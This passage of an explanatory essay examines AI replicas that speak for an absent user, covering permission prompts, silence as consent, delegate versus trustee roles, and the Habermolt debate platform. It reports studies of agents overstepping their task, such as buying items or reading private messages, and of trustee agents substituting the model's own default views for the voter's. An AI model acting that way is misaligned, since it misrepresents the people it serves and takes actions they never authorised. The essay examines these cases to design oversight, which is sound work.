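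Agreement with people was a poor measure of whether a model responds to the details that matter. On the benchmark, a crude rule that looked for phrases suggesting risk or missing information agreed with three human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The press office should test a replica with similar pairs, keeping the draft the same and changing the recipient from a colleague to a reporter.

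### What people do when an agent asks

Asking protects Ines only if she reads the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent, in a trial with 113 people from outside the software industry. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

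One group approved or denied each action. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The difference between the rule-writers and the AI reviewer group wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

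Those approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about the call approved it, and an action the user approves is arguably no longer unauthorised. It is more worrying that rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 prompts they got during the day about actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take.

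The action most like speaking for someone was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Among people who decided every action, 7 of 34 approved the post, compared with 15 of 31 rule-writers who received a prompt. Yan can't explain the difference, and the rule-writers saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". Still, Yan seems right to conclude that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", because it postpones the decision until the prompt arrives, when the person may be in a hurry.

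Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who see such prompts at work and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee at first worried about permissions but "stopped caring" because the requests all looked alike. These are self-reports, so the true level of inattention may be higher.

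Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, not a settled preference. If Ines approves five extensions in a row from an airport queue, the replica shouldn't conclude that she wants it to grant the sixth without asking. This risk arises whenever software uses a person's past answers to learn what it may do without permission.

The users in both studies were also at their screens, and the participants in Yan's trial had nothing real at stake. Ines would be elsewhere, answering questions about words that will appear under her name. She might read more carefully because her reputation is at risk, or less carefully because she is busy. Either way, c should include both the minute she spends on a question and the chance that it makes her less attentive to the next one. If the replica asks her about twenty trivial replies, she may approve the twenty-first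 without reading it, even if it announces her support for the campaign.

### How to ask

A good question shows Ines exactly what she would be approving. If the replica asks "May I comment on the new study?" and she says yes, she has approved words she hasn't seen. It could instead send her this:

> A reporter wants your comment by 5 p.m. on yesterday's sugar-tax study. I would send: "The result is interesting, but I'd want to see how they measured consumption." The comment would appear in a national newspaper under your name. I found nothing you have written about this study, and you usually read the data first. May I send these exact words? If you don't reply, I'll say you are travelling.

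This shows her the wording, the audience, the reason for doubt and what will happen if she ignores it. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the user can undo an action, which in this case she could not.

The replica should also distinguish between needing a fact, as in "Which dataset does the partner need?", and needing permission, as in "May I move the deadline by three weeks?" A yes answers only the second question. When an agent in *DelegationBench* ended a task with a question, the researchers replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents then went ahead 97.5% of the time after simple requests for permission, but only 33.3% of the time after questions about timing, probably because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or on Friday?"

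A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. If Ines rejects the comment above, she may be objecting to the wording, to this newspaper or to any comment on the study. The replica could let her choose between "not these words" and "nothing about this study", so that it doesn't send her another draft when she doesn't want one.

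According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), handing a decision to a person is most valuable before an agent commits to an action, and its value may fall as side effects build up. The replica should therefore ask about the deadline before it tells the partner anything. Questions that can wait could go into one daily message. This would interrupt Ines less often, but a long list may encourage her to approve everything at once.

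### When no answer comes

LookOut treated silence as a no. If the user didn't respond, it waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This is a good default for a replica, because silence may only mean that Ines has no signal. She can change the default before she leaves by telling the office, for example, "Grant extensions of up to three weeks if I haven't answered within two days". Her silence will then count as a yes for those extensions.

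Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This works for someone who is watching the screen, but if Ines can't see the countdown, the action is approved automatically when it ends.

The replica can often do something useful without Ines's answer. Her rules allow it to restate a view she has already published, with the date. She could also leave it a few approved sentences about the tax for questions she expects. One participant in Hu and colleagues' workshops imagined something similar, giving her avatar her key points before a meeting so that the discussion could continue without her.

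A replica can also give a prediction and label it as one. Telling a colleague planning a meeting that "Ines hasn't seen this, but she has usually wanted the raw data first" is helpful, and the colleague can check with her later. This is riskier with reporters, because "she would probably find it unconvincing" can easily become "she finds it unconvincing" in print. The label also doesn't replace her permission or make it safe to draw on her private emails.

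A replica can also take a smaller, reversible step. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing an hour. A replica can likewise draft an agreement without sending it, or book a room with free cancellation. It has to check that the step is reversible for everyone. Telling a partner "this will probably be fine" commits Ines to very little, but the partner may act on it that afternoon.

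If none of these is suitable, the replica should decline and explain how to reach someone who can decide.

### The four requests again

**(A) Her view of the tax.** Ines has permitted the replica to tell reporters what she has argued in print, with the date. She would probably approve of a correct, dated summary, and it would do little harm if she disliked the phrasing, so the replica can answer without asking her. If the reporter then asks whether she still holds that view, the replica needs to make a new estimate. Her email about her doubts makes her approval less likely, and a false statement about her current view would do more harm. Answering would also go beyond what she has permitted. The replica can ask her, or tell the reporter that it can only describe her published work.

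**(B) Yesterday's study.** She hasn't permitted comments on other people's research, so the replica must ask or decline. She likes to see the data before commenting, and she can't read it before the reporter's deadline. If there is a 10% chance that she would approve any comment today, asking is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1. The replica should say that she is travelling and not contact her. But if the article will include an accusation that her institute hid data, the benefit of a reply she approves of might be 100 instead of 10. Asking would then be worth 8, and the replica should ring her.

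**(C) The public letter.** The replica may not sign, however sure it is. It should ask her, but it can wait until she returns if the campaign is collecting signatures for several more weeks. A question will take much less of her attention then, and she can read the full text and the list of other signatories. If the campaign closes before she returns, the replica can send the letter to her phone. If she doesn't answer, the replica leaves her name off.

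**(D) The deadline.** Ines would very likely approve, but she hasn't given the replica the power to change commitments. With p = 0.98, asking is worth 7.8, and the answer is useful only if it comes soon, so this request is the one most worth interrupting her for. Meanwhile, the replica can tell the partner university not to move its staff yet, because the old deadline stands until someone at the institute confirms a new one. If Ines doesn't reply, her deputy can decide, if authorized to, and should sign the answer in their own name.

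## Replicas that speak for their users in group decisions

Suppose Ines also sits on a five-member panel that will advise the government on the sugar tax. The panel meets while she is away, and she has agreed to let her replica take her place. The reporters only wanted her own view, but the panel has to agree on a common one, so the replica must respond to proposals made after she left.

Political theorists have argued for centuries about how much freedom a stand-in should have. Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* set the terms of the modern debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. *Delegates* follow the stated wishes of the people they represent, while *trustees* use their own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his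 judgment to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin thought both sides were partly right, because representatives must really act, but the people they represent must in some sense act through them. She therefore lets representatives use their judgment as long as the represented person "does not object to what is done in his name".

Ines's replica can claim to be her delegate when she has stated a view that covers the proposal. If another member suggests exempting fruit juice, which she has never mentioned, the replica can still predict what she would say, but it would then be a delegate acting on a guess.

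The replica has a much weaker claim to be Ines's trustee. People choose trustees for their judgment, but Ines chose the replica because it resembles her. If it departs from what she would probably say because it has found a better answer, that judgment comes from the underlying language model.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares how models vote as delegates and as trustees. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then had four models vote on policies for them. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how each option would affect the voter over time and voted for the better one. On contested issues, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default position for 57% of voters when it was a delegate and 72% when it was a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. Across the four models, the match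 rate rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, for Democrats.

The trustees agreed more with experts on subjects like carbon emissions. But the models' default positions already matched the experts' on those subjects, so the same drift towards the default could explain the improvement. The models are also old, and the voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served their interests. Still, if all five members of a panel sent trustees that ran on one model, the trustees might agree because they share that model, and report their agreement as a consensus among five people.

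### The same outcome in different words

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a representative is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person taking part. By this standard, a good delegate for Ines needn't use the words she would have used.

Suppose an AI mediator has drafted the statement "The government should tax sugary drinks". Each panel member comments on the draft, and the mediator revises it.

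| Author | Comment | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | "I'd back this if schools get the money." | Tax sugary drinks, provided that schools get the money |
| Replica 1 | "Fine by me, on condition that the revenue is spent on education." | Tax sugary drinks, provided that schools get the money |
| Replica 2 | "I'd back this, and schools could get the money." | Tax sugary drinks |

Replica 2 changed only a few small words, but those words expressed her condition, and the mediator dropped it. Replica 1 copied almost none of her wording, yet got her the statement she would have got for herself. A test that compared sentences would still score Replica 2 higher. Judging by outcomes ignores differences that don't affect the result and penalises even a tiny one that does. In a longer discussion, an early slip can also change what the other members say next, and the error grows.

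Jarrett and colleagues compare outcomes by *payoff*, a number for how much a participant gains from the final decision. Leaving out some detail, the replica's error is:

error = max over procedures | expected payoff with the person − expected payoff with the replica |

A procedure is a way of turning contributions into a decision, such as a majority vote. The formula takes the worst case because a mistake can go unnoticed under a single procedure. If the other four members support the tax, it passes by majority even if the replica wrongly votes against it. Under a unanimity rule, the same vote would block the tax. So a replica that looks faithful on a panel that always outvotes it may still misrepresent Ines.

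#### The experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediator model drafted a group statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critiques, and tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. They replaced either one member's critique or the whole group's with ones the models wrote, and ran the mediator again.

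When untrained models replaced people, the revised statements had clearly worse payoffs for those people, but with trained models the payoffs hardly changed. The person's opinions and critiques on other questions helped the models most, and demographic facts alone were much less useful.

In one example, a participant agreed with a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would make rich people leave. The trained 1-billion-parameter model left out this worry and wrote that it agreed and that the statement captured "the nuances of the issue well", while the 30-billion-parameter model included the worry.

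The task was easier than Ines's because every person had already written an opinion on the question, and the models only had to apply it to a draft. Replacing a single critique was also a lenient test. The researchers observed that the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the rest, so a replica could misrepresent the only dissenter in a group and still score well.

The payoffs were themselves predictions. Another model, also with 1 billion parameters, estimated how much each participant would agree with the new statements, and nobody asked the participants themselves. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They say they built theirs for simulation, such as trying out a decision procedure before real people use it, and that they don't advocate deploying them as substitutes for human accountability. They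 trained the models to imitate people, including their biases, rather than to be truthful.

#### What the outcome leaves out

Outcome equivalence compares sending the replica with Ines taking part herself, but taking part might have changed her mind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent that had interviewed them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent went for them. The difference was small, but the discussions were short and the other speakers were all AI. After weeks of argument with four colleagues, Ines might move much further from the views in her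 archive.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. How accurately people thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between the first two ratings. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". But people rated taking part and sending an agent as about equally fair, so they didn't seem to feel cheated by being represented.

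A replica can also be unfaithful by arguing more effectively than its user would. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents pulled the final budget towards their person's preferences when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. If Ines says little in meetings and her replica writes a hundred words in every round, the panel's decision may end up closer to her view than if she had attended herself. She might be delighted with that result, but the other members would have grounds to object.

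Finally, Ines might have chosen not to take part. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes models that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes, so that people who miss some rounds of a repeated vote don't lose out. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tests a similar idea with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 voting scenarios, but acknowledges that abstaining often sends "a powerful message for democratic change". If Ines were boycotting the panel because the government had picked its members unfairly, a replica in her seat would break the boycott even if it voted as she would have.

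### Habermolt

Researchers have also let agents like these loose on a public website. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a platform where AI agents join debates on political and ethical questions while their users are away. It works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written profile of their views, its *memory*, which it uses in every debate.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion for its user. The user may not know about the debate. Users can also send the agent to a particular debate, in which case it interviews them about the topic first.
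3. Agents can propose a joint statement, and each agent ranks all the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the proposals in pairs, picks the winner. When someone adds a proposal, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look.
4. Once a week, the user gets an email that shows one of the agent's recent actions and links to a page where they can edit or withdraw it. Another model chooses the action most likely to misrepresent the user.

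So for a while, Ines's ranking could include a proposal that neither she nor her agent had read.

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 debates and collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised averaged 0.745, and those based on a topic interview averaged 0.649. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

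Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, because users may agree with one another. The comparison also included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who do interviews may already have more distinctive views. But agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't specific to one model. Agents with longer profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions either. That fits the survey results, in which replicas were poor at predicting a person's stance on subjects far from their data. The agents are instructed to reply "I don't have a clear position on this" if the profile gives no clear signal, and for many of these debates that may have been the most faithful reply.

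Users rarely corrected any of this. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

Those who did often found the agent's claims too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with exceptions for national security. The claims may be so strong partly because the site instructs agents to open with a clear claim and not to use words like "however". Other users wanted the agent to acknowledge a second position, and one complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

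### Silence after notice

It would be convenient to treat the other 83 users as satisfied. Silence can sometimes be real consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks, "Any objections?" The members say nothing, and in doing so they agree to the change. Simmons gives five conditions for reading silence this way:

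1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for the person.

Habermolt makes objecting fairly easy and harmless, but a user who never opens the email doesn't know that anyone is waiting for an answer. Debates stay open until their creators close them, and users can edit their agents' opinions at any time, so there is no point at which silence counts as approval. The email also features only one action a week, so users get no notice of the rest. European data protection law treats silence similarly. In *Orange Romania*, the EU's highest court quotes a passage stating that "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not count as consent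 to the use of personal data.

Silence could still be evidence that Ines approves, even if it isn't permission. The strength of this evidence depends on how often she would speak up about a mistake. Suppose 80% of her replica's statements are fine, she opens one review email in five, and she corrects half the mistakes she reads. She will stay silent about all the good statements and 90% of the bad ones. Her silence raises the chance that a statement is fine from 80% to about 82%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9). If she read every email and corrected nine mistakes in ten, her silence would raise the chance to about 98%.

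The replica therefore shouldn't learn from Ines's silence unless it has confirmation that she read the statement. The panel also shouldn't treat her silence as ratification, which in law usually requires her to know what she is approving. Simmons allows an exception if the person confirms that they mean their silence as consent, and Ines can give that confirmation beforehand for routine matters.

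### Reviewing a random sample

Habermolt's emails show users the riskiest action because that is the best use of a minute of their attention. But if Ines reviews the ten riskiest of 500 statements and rejects five, she learns little about the other 490. Low and colleagues say their own data have the same limitation, since roughly half the detailed corrections followed a special email about actions the researchers had picked as high-risk.

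If she reviews 50 statements chosen at random and rejects five, she can estimate that about 10% of all 500 are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 22%. At a minute per statement, the review would take her 50 minutes.

A random sample can also catch mistakes that the risk score misses. Habermolt's model scores each action by comparing it with the user's stored profile. If Ines's profile wrongly records that she wants the tax revenue to go to hospitals, a statement that repeats the error will match the profile and look safe. Random review gives her a chance of seeing it, but will usually miss rare, serious mistakes, so she should also keep getting the riskiest items.

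A user's answers will be less informative if she sees her replica's version first. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that expressed their preferences about home energy. The participants corrected their agents' descriptions of them, then tried out and refined the agents. Afterwards, ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when people and agents answered new questions separately, agreement between a person and their agent ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents resembled one another more than the people did, and they never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did.

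Some participants' views had moved towards their agents' views. One participant wanted cheap energy tariffs for poor households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent pointed out that this would be hard on some households, and the participant said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The approval may be sincere, but it isn't evidence that the agent had predicted the participant's view. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and opinions on unfamiliar subjects shift from week to week anyway.

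The press office can check separately whether the replica predicted Ines's answer and whether she approves of what it said. It first shows her only the question, and compares the sentence or two she writes with the replica's answer. She then reads what the replica said and marks whether she would have let it stand.

### Correcting what the group has already used

Suppose Ines finds the error about hospitals. On Habermolt, a correction usually updates the agent's profile, which improves its future opinions but leaves its earlier opinions in similar debates unchanged. The user has to find and fix each one, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the profile into entries and recording which contributions each entry shaped. Ines could then correct the entry about hospitals and get a list of every contribution that relied on it.

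They also suggest asking users whether the agent got something wrong or the users have changed their minds, because the two cases need different corrections. If Ines never wanted the money to go to hospitals, every statement that she did was false, and she should withdraw them all. If she wanted it in March and changed her mind in June, the March statements were accurate, and adding a date and a note is enough.

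Fell describes a correction that was applied too broadly. A participant opposed the special tariffs for poor households, so this was added to the agent's description. The agent later opposed a new proposal that involved such tariffs, although the participant was neutral about it. Ines should therefore record which cases a correction covers, for example "schools rather than hospitals, for this tax".

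Ines can't fix the panel's problem by editing her profile. Other members may have given up a demand in response to something her replica said, and withdrawing the remark doesn't restore their demands. If the panel voted, it can recount with her corrected vote. If the result is the same, it can publish a correction and keep its recommendation. If the result changes or the false remark persuaded someone, the members need to reopen the discussion, preferably with Ines on the phone.
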